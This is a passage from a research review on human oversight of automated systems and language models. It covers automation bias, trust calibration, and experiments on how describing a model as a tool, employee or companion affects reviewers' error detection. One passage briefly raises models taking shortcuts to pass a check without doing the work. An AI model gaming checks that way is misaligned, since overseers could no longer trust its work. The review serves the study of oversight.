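Participants who thought that more of the instructions had been wrong made fewer commission errors (a correlation of −0.44). Skitka's summary reverses this relationship, apparently because of a sign error. Commission errors were more strongly correlated (0.66) with a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map. These correlations come from a questionnaire that 39 people answered afterwards. Anyone who caught the aid's mistakes would naturally report more of them, so the correlations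 can't show that a belief caused anybody to check.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. A person with several tasks will sensibly check the automated one less often. Usually nothing bad happens, which encourages them to check even less. Because failures are rare, they may go a long time before learning that they check too rarely. Two findings support this explanation. People became complacent mainly when other tasks competed for their attention, and they missed more failures when a system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts as well as novices, and simple practice didn't eliminate them.

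Looking at the right information isn't always enough to catch an error. In some experiments, people followed wrong advice after looking at the readings that contradicted it. A record of which answers a reviewer opened, and for how long, will therefore overestimate how much they really checked.

On this account, a machine's recent performance affects how much people trust it more than their beliefs about what it is. A developer who firmly believes that a coding agent is only autocomplete would still check its work less carefully after accepting fifty good changes in a row.

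### The expectation that machines are perfect

In a competing line of research, beliefs about machines matter a great deal. Researchers propose that people expect machines to be nearly perfect and other people to make mistakes, a belief they call the perfect automation schema. It predicts that people will lose more trust in a machine than in another person after seeing an error.

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked students to look at slides of terrain around Fort Sill, an army base in Oklahoma, and say whether a camouflaged soldier was present. The students also saw an automated aid's answer. They trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids. Students who were told why the aid might err trusted it and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted. Explaining a system may therefore not make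 people better at supervising it, since an explanation can make an error seem understandable and forgivable without helping people spot later ones.

Poornima Madhavan and Douglas Wiegmann compared machines with people more directly in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems* (2007). Participants screened images of luggage with help from an adviser, which the experimenters described as a person or a machine and as an expert or a novice. When the adviser was right only 70% of the time, people relied less on the "expert" machine than on the "expert" person. Calling the adviser a machine or a person mattered mainly when it was also called an expert and made repeated, visible mistakes.

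*Almost Human* (De Visser et al., 2016) found that people lost trust more slowly in advisers that were more human-like. In three experiments, participants received advice from a computer, an animated character or a human, and the advice gradually got worse. The differences in trust were larger when participants were more uncertain, and largely disappeared when the advisers also behaved in a human-like way to repair trust.

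De Visser and colleagues call this slower loss "trust resilience". The advice was getting worse, so the people who kept trusting it were making a mistake. If the person view has the same effect on reviewers, they will go on accepting work from a model that has started to fail. Resilience helps only when a generally reliable system makes one conspicuous blunder and people would otherwise give up on it too soon.

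The finding may not be reliable. *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* reports an attempt to replicate it with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. They guessed alone, saw a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, and then gave a final answer. The accuracy of the recommendations fell from 100% to 0% in four steps. Trust fell in somewhat different ways for the different advisers, but the study found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

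Recent experiments have also failed to find that people are harsher on machines than on humans. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave people a simulated X-ray task with support described as coming from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect, then imperfect, then perfect again. Participants trusted the expert most, the AI next and the novice least. Trust fell after the failures and then recovered, and participants were equally forgiving of all three. In a hiring task, Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, found that people judged a mostly male preselection of candidates, which suggested bias, no differently whether the support came from a human, a machine or both.

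One possible reason is that the older aids were obscure devices, while most people have now heard that AI makes mistakes. Another is the choice of human for comparison, since the AI in Rieger and colleagues' experiment ranked above one person and below the other. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that reviewers today start out expecting a language model to be perfect. A reviewer told to treat a model "like a colleague" may imagine a senior partner or an intern, whose work would need quite different amounts of checking.

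### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Researchers who study judgment and forecasting had a similar disagreement. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to make predictions, such as how well business school applicants would do on the course. Participants chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's predictions or a human's, often their own. Those who had watched the model perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They seemed to lose more confidence in the model after seeing its mistakes than they lost in a person who made similar ones.

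Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. They moved further toward the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought the same advice came from other people.

These results are compatible because the experiments tested different situations. Most of Logg and colleagues' participants had no opportunity to see the algorithm fail, while the aversion in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments appeared after people had seen an algorithm err. Logg and colleagues also found that appreciation weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, so people may prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's and still prefer their own. Appreciation was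 also weaker among professional forecasters, who gave less weight to advice and were less accurate as a result.

The kind of task explains some of the remaining variation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) proposes that people prefer AI to humans only if they think it is more capable and that the decision doesn't need to account for an individual's circumstances. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers tested this on more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI for predicting a product's sales or dating a painting. If either condition was missing, they preferred a human. The evidence is a little indirect, because coders rated how capable AI would seem in each context and how personal the task was.

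On average, people are slightly averse to AI. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) combined 440 results from consumer experiments with 76,142 people and found an average effect of −0.21 standard deviations. They argue that this aversion depends strongly on context, is changing quickly, and is often a product of how researchers study it. The effect also varied with the name researchers gave the AI, which is some evidence that labels matter.

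These studies make it unlikely that the label "AI" always shifts reviewers' trust in the same direction. The same person might accept a model's sales forecast with little checking and then read its letter to a patient with great suspicion, so an experiment that used only one of those tasks would give a misleading picture of how that person reviews. However, the studies did not measure error catching. A person can dislike AI advice and be no better at telling when it is wrong, and the aversion that protects them from bad advice also makes them reject good advice.

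### Accountability, training and a second person

The skeptic argued that conditions matter more than views. Accountability is the condition that automation researchers tested most directly. In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance on the flight task. Students who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer omission and commission errors. Being accountable for accuracy made people check more, even though the experimenters had told them nothing new about what the aid was or how it worked.

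The effect was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only when they looked through the data afterwards, and it may arise because careful pilots both feel more accountable and check more. It is still consistent with the students' questionnaire answers, since the students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility made the most errors.

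If people check more carefully because they feel responsible, the skeptic's distinction between conditions and views becomes harder to maintain. A mental model could affect checking by changing how responsible people feel. For example, managers might feel less answerable for an AI's work when their company describes it as an employee.

Skitka tried several other remedies in a second experiment with 144 students, who flew either alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and two other groups that they must. They also explained omission and commission errors, and how to avoid them, to one of the two groups that had to check. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

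Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt made a difference to either kind of error. The second person also had multiplication problems to work through, as a stand-in for a co-pilot's other duties. Only the explanation of the two errors helped, reducing commission errors to 2.59 out of 6, compared with 3.31 for the group told they must check and 3.84 for the group told they could. No remedy reduced omission errors.

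Explaining how people go wrong when they use an aid therefore helped the students more than ordering them to be careful, though it taught them nothing new about the machine itself. They still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka doesn't report whether they also began to ignore correct instructions, so the explanation may only have made them more suspicious of every instruction, not better at judging which were wrong.

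### What carries over to fluent text

Reviewing a language model's answer differs from watching a gauge in ways that make some of the older results unreliable as a guide.

In the flight experiments, a perfect source of information was on the same screen as the aid, so checking took a second. To check a citation, a reviewer has to find the source and read it, and some claims can't be settled by any source. These difficulties should make reviewers check even less than the students did. But the students had to keep a joystick on target the whole time, and an editor reading a single draft has no such distraction. On Parasuraman and Manzey's account, a developer who supervises six coding agents at once would be more complacent than that editor.

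The aid also had a single, stable error rate, so it made sense to ask how much people should trust it. In their standard review of the subject, *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) concluded that trust guides reliance on a machine without completely determining it. They wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust, and they separated three properties of trust. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the whole machine.

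Trust that is calibrated only on average gives a language model's reviewer little help. Suppose a model is right on 95% of routine requests and 55% of unusual ones, and three quarters of requests are routine, so it is right 85% of the time overall. A reviewer who expects 85% accuracy on every request has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but will check the routine answers too much and the unusual ones far too little. GPT-4's results on ciphers, where accuracy depended on how probable the answer was, suggest that the gap between easy and hard cases can be this wide even within one task. Reviewers would need resolution and specificity, which are hard to develop without regular feedback on which answers were right.

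The older aids also gave an alarm, an instruction or a number, which was either right or wrong, whereas a page of text can be right in thirty places, wrong in two, and leave out something important. Omissions are more worrying because nothing Skitka tried in the second experiment reduced omission errors. If a coding agent doesn't mention that a file is missing, rereading its report won't reveal the omission, so the reviewer needs their own list of what should be there.

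The expectation that machines are perfect is the finding least likely to carry over to language models. It can make people trust a machine more at first, and they should then lose that trust sharply, but only if they notice an error. Dzindolet and colleagues' students saw the aid make mistakes, but a reviewer may never notice a well-written false sentence, and then has no reason to trust the model less. The errors that reviewers do notice may be silly ones, such as a miscounted list, and these could make them distrust work that is sound. It is also unclear whether people would judge a system that converses in ordinary language by the standard they apply to machines or the one they apply to people.

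The findings about attention and responsibility should hold up better, because they depend on how people behave when something else does most of their work. Reviewers will probably check less after a long run of good answers, whatever they believe about language models, and check more when they feel answerable for the result. The failure of the "Verify" prompt should also carry over. The prompt appeared with every instruction, right or wrong, so it didn't help the students decide which ones to check. The standing warnings under chatbots' text boxes that the model can make mistakes have the same weakness.

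## Does describing a model as a tool, colleague or companion change what reviewers catch?

Two research groups have come close to running the direct test with language models. Chen and colleagues showed participants their videos about machines, tools and companions, then gave them a set of factual answers, half of them wrong. Emma Wiles of Boston University and researchers at the consulting firm BCG gave managers flawed documents and varied how they described the author. In both experiments, the description made almost no difference on average. In the first, it seemed to matter only when an answer contradicted itself, and in the second, only among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their organization charts.

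### Earlier studies measured opinions and advice-taking

Earlier researchers also varied how they described an AI system, but mostly asked people what they thought of it. Khadpe and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration*, introduced a chat assistant with metaphors that suggested either low or high competence. Hidden human operators, who didn't know which metaphor the user had seen, wrote the replies. People who saw a low-competence metaphor rated the assistant more favorably after using it. The same could happen with preference ratings, since a mediocre answer looks better to someone who expected a bad one.

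Inie and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people about fictitious AI products. Some read descriptions that used human terms, and others read ones that did not. Overall, the human-like wording did not make people trust the products more, and the kind of product seemed to matter more than the wording.

In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025), 410 people rated a model's mental capacities, then made decisions that they could revise after seeing its advice. People who thought the model was more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more capacity for experience, such as having feelings, took it slightly less often. So "treating the model like a person" combines two beliefs that may have opposite effects on reliance. But the researchers didn't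 manipulate these beliefs, so the study can't show that either one changed how often people took the advice.

### What the videos changed

Chen and colleagues tried to change people's beliefs about language models with videos. The machine video explained next-word prediction, using the example of how a model might finish the sentence "My favorite summer activity is going to the…". The tool video listed uses and gave tips on writing requests. The companion video compared talking to a model with talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you" and called models "social and intelligent beings".

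In the first study, 470 American adults without a computing background rated how far language models possess each of 40 mental capacities, on a scale from 1 to 7. The companion video raised the average ratings for cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and remembering (5.0, against 4.5 in the other groups), and for emotional capacities (2.2 against 1.6). Although the companion video made models seem more like people, its viewers trusted models' output less than viewers of the tool video did (4.3 against 4.8).

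The second study tested how people used a model's answers. In August 2025, 604 people each answered eight two-choice questions with help from a fictitious model called Theta. One question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to travel from the mouth to the stomach. The task came from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), which found that people respond much more to whether an answer is consistent than to whether it is correct.

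Half of Theta's answers were correct, and half of both the correct and the incorrect answers contradicted themselves. One answer said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then that Jamaica has completely banned diving there, then that licensed companies run diving tours. The researchers had GPT-4o write most of the contradictory answers and told it to put the contradiction in the middle, where a careful reader would probably catch it and a skimmer would miss it.

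People gave the same answer as Theta 76% of the time with no video, 75% after the machine video, 74% after the tool video and 77% after the companion video. These differences could easily be due to chance. But the machine video did make a difference when the researchers analysed the two kinds of answer separately.

| Participants who gave Theta's answer | All groups | Machine video |
|---|---|---|
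| When Theta's answer was consistent | 85% | 87% |
| When Theta's answer contradicted itself | 62% | 57% |

The 62% includes the people who saw the machine video. The other three groups averaged about 64%, which is about seven percentage points higher than the machine-video group. Chen and colleagues preregistered this comparison, and differences this large between the groups would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. That is reasonable evidence for a single experiment, but nobody has repeated it yet.

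The people who saw the machine video accepted consistent answers at least as often as everyone else, so they were not simply more suspicious. If rejecting a contradictory answer counts as a hit and rejecting a consistent one as a false alarm, sensitivity ($d'$) was about 0.96 after the machine video and 0.73 across all groups. A person who ignored Theta and guessed would still match its answer half the time, so the machine group's 57% agreement with contradictory answers means that many of them gave those answers very little weight.

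### Rejecting more answers without getting more right

Noticing contradictions did not help people find the right answer. They agreed with Theta 71% of the time when it was correct and 80% of the time when it was wrong. This difference fell just short of statistical significance, and it gives no sign that people could tell when Theta was right. Their own answers were correct about 45% of the time, less often than they would have been by guessing at random, probably because the questions came from topics on which common beliefs are often mistaken. People were also more confident, and spent less time, when Theta was wrong.

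Consistent and contradictory answers were both correct 45% of the time, so a person who learned to distrust the contradictory ones gained nothing. In Kim and colleagues' original task, only wrong answers contradicted themselves, so the same distrust would have helped. The machine video might therefore look useful in the original task but not in this version, even if people behaved the same way in both.

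Chen and colleagues break down accuracy by whether Theta was correct and whether it was consistent, but not by which video participants saw, so we can't tell from the lower agreement after the machine video whether it helped anyone detect wrong answers. The video probably had little effect on accuracy, unless viewers rejected the contradictory answers that were wrong and kept those that were right.

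Scoring people only on their final answers may also miss some of the errors they caught. A text that contradicts itself contains at least one false statement, even if its conclusion is correct, and an editor would want to know. Participants clearly noticed something, because they spent 77 seconds on questions with a contradictory answer and 57 on the others, and were about twice as likely to write a follow-up question (43% against 22%). If Chen and colleagues had asked people to mark the sentences that couldn't be right, they might have found that the machine video helped people catch contradictions.

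It is hard to tell which part of the machine video had the effect. Its script never mentions that models get facts wrong. It also didn't make people dislike models, since people who saw it in the first study felt more positive about them than people who saw no video. Perhaps people who had just learned that a model produces one likely word after another found it easier to believe that its sentences didn't fit together. The machine group in the first study also took a short quiz on the mechanism, and if the second study kept that quiz, it might have encouraged closer reading. The effect could therefore come from what people learned about how models work rather than from the word "machine".

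It is not very surprising that the companion video didn't detectably increase reliance. In the second study, people who rated the model's cognitive capacities higher agreed with Theta more often, much as Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found, but the relationship was weak. If this relationship were causal, and each point on the rating scale had the effect that Chen and colleagues estimated, the half-point increase in ratings from the companion video would raise agreement by about one and a half percentage points. Agreement was higher than in the other groups by about that amount, but a study with 150 people per video can't distinguish such a small effect from none.

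Experience with Theta also seemed to weaken the videos' effect on people's beliefs. Among people who saw the companion video, those who rated Theta's cognitive capacities after the eight questions gave them 5.4, compared with 5.8 among those who rated them before the questions. The tool group showed a similar drop. The evidence for these drops is modest, and Theta contradicted itself far more often than a current model would. However, a reviewer who works with a model every day sees many more than eight answers.

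### Identical documents from a tool, an AI employee and a human employee

In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to ordinary reviewing. They first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, of whom 31% said their leaders presented AI as an employee or teammate and 23% said their organization listed AI agents on its organization or workflow charts. One senior executive described an agent with a job description and performance targets, "just like anyone else".

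About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for the experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents, in which the researchers had planted errors. Managers in the same field reviewed the same documents but read different introductions. Some read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Others read that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who had reported to them for six months and appeared on the department's organization chart. The rest read the same about Alex, a recently hired human employee.

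The main measure was F1, which combines recall and precision. Managers who thought they had used a tool scored 0.48 on average and caught 41% of the errors. The AI employee label changed the average F1 by −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to +0.03, so the experiment rules out all but small average effects. The human employee label made no difference on average either.

Wiles and colleagues then grouped managers by whether their own firms had AI agents on their charts. The table shows how many points out of 100 each label changed the results by, compared with the tool label.

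| | AI employee, firms without AI on charts | AI employee, firms with AI on charts | Human employee, firms with AI on charts | Tool-label average, firms with AI on charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | +1.5 | −6.9 | +5.2 | 44 |
| Recall | +1.5 | −7.1 | +5.3 | 37 |
| Precision | −1.2 | −7.7 | +2.1 | 70 |
| Asked for further review at a possible cost | −3.1 | +22.1 | −13.7 | 50 |
| Responsibility assigned to self | +0.5 | −9.3 | +6.2 | 51 |
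| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +1.7 | +8.4 | −20.0 | 19 |

In firms with AI on their charts, the AI employee label lowered both recall and precision. If the documents had contained 100 errors, these managers would have caught about 37 and raised about 16 false alarms under the tool label, compared with about 30 caught and 18 false alarms under the AI employee label. Greater trust or skipped documents would have reduced false alarms, so the results look more like a loss of sensitivity, as if the managers were reading less attentively. The fall in precision is less certain than the fall in recall, because the difference between the two kinds of firm was not statistically significant for precision.

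### How far to trust the organization-chart result

Wiles and colleagues explain the difference between firms reasonably: managers who have never seen an AI employee may dismiss the label as a gimmick, while those whose firms already have them will take it seriously. They did not find the same pattern when they divided the managers by daily AI use, firm size or whether they worked in the technology industry. This makes it less likely that having AI on the chart is just a proxy for being a large or enthusiastic firm.

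But the result depends on few people, only about 55 for each label if 23% of the managers who submitted reviews worked at such firms. The effect of the AI employee label on F1 differed between the two kinds of firm by 8.4 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 16. The charts in the March 2026 draft use 90% intervals, which make the results look more certain. An experiment with this much noise could reliably detect only a difference of about 11 points or more. Significant effects found in noisy experiments tend to be overestimated, so the true effect is probably smaller than 7 points of F1, if it exists. The researchers registered their outcomes in advance, but the draft doesn't describe the comparison between firms as registered.

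To get a more precise estimate, the main analysis assumes that the gap between the tool and human labels is the same in both kinds of firm. It then uses both the tool and human groups to estimate how managers at firms with AI on their charts would normally perform. But managers at those firms seem to have done somewhat better under the human label, which raises the baseline for the AI employee label. A rough calculation from the published estimates suggests that without the equal-gap assumption, the 8.4-point difference would shrink to about 7 and would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The increase in requests for further review would still be significant.

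The human employee group is still useful because it suggests that the word "employee" alone doesn't make managers careless. At firms with AI on their charts, F1 was about 12 points lower for work attributed to ALEX-3 than for work attributed to Alex. Wiles and colleagues also compare the AI and human employee labels directly in a separate table, but it reports the same regression with a different reference group, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

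Firms were not randomly assigned to put AI on their charts, and those that did were larger than other firms and had more middle managers in the sample. They were also more likely to describe AI both as a tool (76% against 56%) and as a teammate (51% against 24%), so their managers had been hearing both descriptions. A manager who has worked with a reliable AI agent for months may have learned to check its work less, as people become complacent about other automated systems. The words "AI employee" might remind that manager of the agent they already trust. In that case, the managers' past experience would explain the drop, and removing agents from the chart might not reverse it.

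### Responsibility and requests for a second reviewer

Wiles thinks the managers felt less responsible. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she says that people who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it themselves, but if they start calling the spreadsheet Steve, they may come to think that Steve made it. Her explanation fits the automation studies in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more.

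The results partly support this. At firms with AI on their charts, managers assigned themselves about 51% of the responsibility under the tool label and about 42% under the AI employee label. This drop differed from the change at other firms only at the weaker 10% significance level. Managers also assigned responsibility after the review, so those who knew they had done a poor job may have been looking for someone else to blame.

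In other groups of managers, responsibility shifted with little or no loss of accuracy. At firms with fewer than 1,000 employees, the AI employee label moved about 5.5 points of responsibility onto the AI system, but F1 didn't fall. That shift was a clearer result than the one for firms with AI on their charts. At firms without AI on their charts, the human employee label reduced the managers' own share of responsibility by about 6 points and F1 by only 1.4. So feeling less responsible doesn't always make people check less carefully. It may do so only when they also believe that the author is competent or that someone else will check.

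The requests for further review are harder to interpret than the press coverage suggests. Almost all managers asked for a second reviewer when asking carried no penalty. The researchers then gave managers who asked three bonus tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors, and took three away if they had caught more. Under these rules, half of the managers with AI on their charts asked when the AI was labeled a tool. Labeling it an employee raised that share by 22 percentage points, or 44%.

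Most managers in the experiment caught fewer than half of the errors, so asking for help was often the right choice, although Wiles told HRD that managers were "kicking it down the road". Among managers with AI on their charts, the AI employee label made decisions about whether to ask match actual performance about 17 points more often, partly because managers who saw that label had caught fewer errors and so needed help more. If a company provides the second reviewer, the finished document might contain fewer errors, though the review would take another person's time. It might contain more errors if the second reviewer also assumes that somebody else has checked.

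### Where the 16% and 18% come from

Among managers at firms with AI on their organization charts, F1 fell by about 0.07 from 0.44, a drop of 16%. HRD gives the same figure for these managers, citing a version of the study published in July 2026 with the subtitle "Evidence on Delegation and Oversight". HRD calls it a reduction in error detection, but F1 also depends on the number of false alarms.

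BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) reports an 18% reduction in errors identified when managers reviewed an AI employee's work, but doesn't explain the calculation. In the March draft, recall at firms with AI on their charts fell by about 7 points from 37, a 19% decrease, so the 18% may be a slightly different estimate of the same drop.

The 18% reduction can't be the effect on managers in general. Managers caught 41% of the errors under the tool label, so an 18% reduction would be more than 7 points, and the March draft's results for all managers rule out a drop of much more than 4. Yet BCG's summary doesn't mention that the effect was limited to some firms. *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (O'Donnell, 2026), an MIT Technology Review article, presents both the 18% reduction and the 44% increase in requests for review as if they applied to everyone in the study.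 Fortune (2026) also reports that managers in the AI employee group identified fewer errors. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, write in a short summary that humanizing AI can reduce the quality of review, but they don't specify for whom.

Two more careful accounts, Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* and The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times, say that the label made little difference overall. Krass adds that managers checked most carefully when they thought a human had done the work. That may be true at firms with AI on their org charts, but the average F1 was nearly identical for the human employee and tool labels.

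### What else changed along with the label

The two versions of the experiment differed in more than how they described the AI. In the tool version, the manager had drafted the documents ("you used an AI tool") and had only recently started using the tool. In the AI employee version, the AI employee had drafted them and had been on the team for six months. Managers might check their own drafts more carefully than a subordinate's, and a new system's work more carefully than a familiar one's, regardless of how they think of AI. The experiment would have separated these explanations better with a fourth group, told that an AI tool had produced the documents without their involvement and that their team had used the tool for six months.

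Some managers also missed the description. About 24% of those in the tool group could not say afterwards who had drafted the documents, compared with about 11% in the AI employee group. This probably weakened whatever effects the labels had, but reviewers at work may also forget how their company describes the system that produced a draft.

Executives who call AI an employee often hope the label will make the technology seem less foreign and encourage people to use it. The label didn't increase managers' interest in adopting AI, but about 90% of them were already interested, which left little room for an increase.

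Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees, with defined roles, regular evaluation and explicit accountability. This sounds like the opposite of BCG's advice, but both hold humans responsible, which may be the important part. Wiles wants every agent to have a human owner who answers for its mistakes, and Fuller wants humans to remain responsible for oversight. Neither experiment tested whether naming an owner would prevent the loss of accuracy. If Wiles is right about responsibility, it should, and companies could then describe agents as tools or employees without losing accuracy.

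### The description that neither experiment tested

The ALEX-3 description and the companion video both present the model as something like a person. Neither suggests that a model might pursue a goal other than the reviewer's, such as passing a check without doing the work, so neither experiment tested the agent view.

The results for a friendly companion or a loyal subordinate are a poor guide to the effect of describing a model as an agent that takes shortcuts. People who expect shortcuts might check harder, because they no longer assume that the model shares their aims. But attributing a motive to the model also gives them somebody to blame, which could reduce their own sense of responsibility, as Wiles suspects the name ALEX-3 did.

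Neither task would test that description well. Theta answered trivia questions and had no check to pass. The managers' documents contained planted errors, but Wiles and colleagues combined them into one score, which can hide opposite effects on different kinds of error. To test the agent view, researchers would need to count shortcuts and accidental errors separately in work that contains both, such as a coding agent's changes to a program.

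## Does knowing how a model works help reviewers catch its errors?

Reviewers can learn much more about how a model produces text from a lesson than from hearing it called a tool or an employee. The evidence so far on whether this knowledge helps them catch errors is thin and somewhat discouraging, though many researchers expect it to help. In the most direct experiment, people who learned how a writing assistant works produced letters with more errors than people who learned only how to use it.

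### Why it should help

Pilots have to learn the logic of their aircraft's automation as well as its controls, so they can predict what it will do and step in before it does something dangerous. Rismani and colleagues expected the same to be true of people using a writing assistant, partly because of a study of drivers.

*The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (Gaspar, Carney and colleagues, 2020) tested 78 people in a driving simulator with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed but slows behind other traffic. Half had done well on a short quiz about the technology and were then taught about it in detail, including what the system fails to detect. The other half had done badly on the quiz and were taught little more than which controls to use. The cruise control did not respond to a slow motorcycle, a work zone and a vehicle that had drifted toward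 the shoulder. Among drivers who switched the system off, the better-informed ones tended to do so sooner (p = .07) and stayed further from the obstacle (p = .04). Two of the better-informed drivers hit the motorcycle, compared with five of the others.

The drivers were not randomly assigned to the groups, and 18 of the 39 better-informed drivers had used adaptive cruise control before, compared with 3 of the 39 others. The better-informed drivers also switched the system off more often in a scenario where it was responding to a slow vehicle, so some of their advantage may have come from being more willing to intervene.

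But this study may not apply to language models, mainly because the drivers could use what they knew to predict where the system might fail. Someone who knows that the radar picks up only what is directly ahead can work out that it may miss a motorcycle at the edge of the lane. On questions about the system's limits, the better-informed drivers scored 92% and the others 47%. A reviewer who knows that a language model produces likely words can't work out in the same way which sentences are risky.

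The research on song recommendations gives weaker support. In a 2012 study, Kulesza and colleagues gave some participants 15 extra minutes of teaching about how a program chose songs. These participants understood the program better than the others throughout the five-day study. The others didn't catch up by using the program, though they became more confident that they understood it. Yet the two groups were about equally satisfied with the songs they got. People whose understanding improved most during the five days were more likely to think that adjusting the program was worth the effort, but the improvement explained only 7% of the variation in their answers.

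*Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), a later study of 17 people, found that participants understood a music recommender best when they received the fullest and most accurate explanations. It also found a slightly negative relationship between understanding the recommender and being satisfied with it, although Rismani and colleagues cite it as evidence that understanding makes people more satisfied. In any case, satisfaction with a playlist is a poor guide to error catching, because there is no independent standard for which songs are wrong.

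Researchers still often recommend teaching users about AI so that they don't rely on it too much. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) suggests telling users how systems work, what they can do and where they fall short. The driving study is a reason to test each kind of information separately, since knowing a system's weak points could help even if knowing how it works doesn't.

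### Cover letters with planted mistakes

Rismani and colleagues recruited 48 people who regularly wrote in English but knew little about AI writing assistants. Each had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. When they pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five continuations from a version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. The program then had the model rewrite two of every five suggestions to include one grammatical or spelling mistake. The researchers chose these mistakes because they are easy to fix and people rarely disagree about them.

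All participants watched a video on how to use the assistant. For half of them, the video also explained that a language model generates the suggestions, that the program filters them, and that the text already in the letter affects what comes next. This half then correctly answered an average of 6.1 out of seven questions about the assistant, compared with 5.2 for the others.

The writing checker Grammarly found more errors in the letters of people who had learned how the assistant works than in the other group's, a difference of 0.67 standard deviations (t(46) = −2.316). The researchers had expected these people to accept fewer flawed suggestions and write cleaner letters. The other group's letters needed about five corrections per 300 words. If the letters in both groups varied by about the same amount, those from the group that had learned how the assistant works would have needed roughly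 two more. The records of what people did while writing show a similar pattern.

| | Learned how to use it | Also learned how it works | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | .015 |
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 14.6% | 22.6% | .084 |
| Suggestions accepted per request | 0.65 | 0.69 | .253 |
| Characters deleted soon after accepting, as a share of accepted text | 17% | 18% | .869 |

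The first row shows the clearest difference (r = .352, a moderate effect). The second row better measures how well people told good suggestions from bad ones, because it doesn't depend on how many suggestions they used, but the difference there was only marginal.

Planted mistakes appeared in 40% of the suggestions, and both groups avoided them much better than they would have by choosing at random. By a rough calculation from the averages, people who had learned only how to use the assistant were about four times as likely to accept a clean suggestion as a flawed one, while those who had also learned how it works were a little over twice as likely.

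### How far to trust the cover-letter result

The finished letters differed in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction, but the researchers used a one-sided test, which is meant to detect a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test gives a p of about .025, which is still significant at the usual .05 level. In a post hoc analysis meant to explain this difference, the researchers examined which suggestions people had accepted, and they didn't correct for multiple comparisons.

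The difference in native language between the groups is a bigger problem. Of the 24 people who learned how the assistant works, 10 were native English speakers, compared with 16 of the other 24. Participants wrote about 60% of their letters themselves, and Grammarly counted their own mistakes along with any they had accepted from the assistant. When Rismani and colleagues adjusted for native language, the group difference was no longer significant for flawed suggestions per word (p = .073) or for the share of accepted suggestions that were flawed (p = .132). Switching to a different statistical test may explain part of that change, because native language had no clear effect. But they report no adjustment for native language in the analysis of errors in the finished letters, the measure that non-native speakers' own mistakes would affect most.

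The pilot study, which had eight participants, found the opposite. Of the suggestions accepted by people who had learned how the assistant works, 11% were flawed, compared with 22% for the others. The main experiment deserves more weight because it had 48 participants, and the researchers may have changed the materials between the two studies. Still, if the pilot participants were split evenly between the two groups, combining the studies shrinks the gap from 8 percentage points to about 5.

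The video that explained the mechanism was also longer, at nearly nine minutes compared with four. Everyone had the same amount of time to write, but people who watched the longer video may have been more tired or less patient. Five of them skipped or wrongly answered a question about whether the assistant relied on AI, and the researchers suspect that the video's length contributed to careless reading. The comparison would have been fairer if the other video had been about as long but had not explained the mechanism.

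These problems leave only weak evidence that the lesson made people worse at catching mistakes. The evidence that it didn't help much is stronger, because a large benefit would probably have shown up despite the imbalance between the groups.

### Overtrust or attention to content

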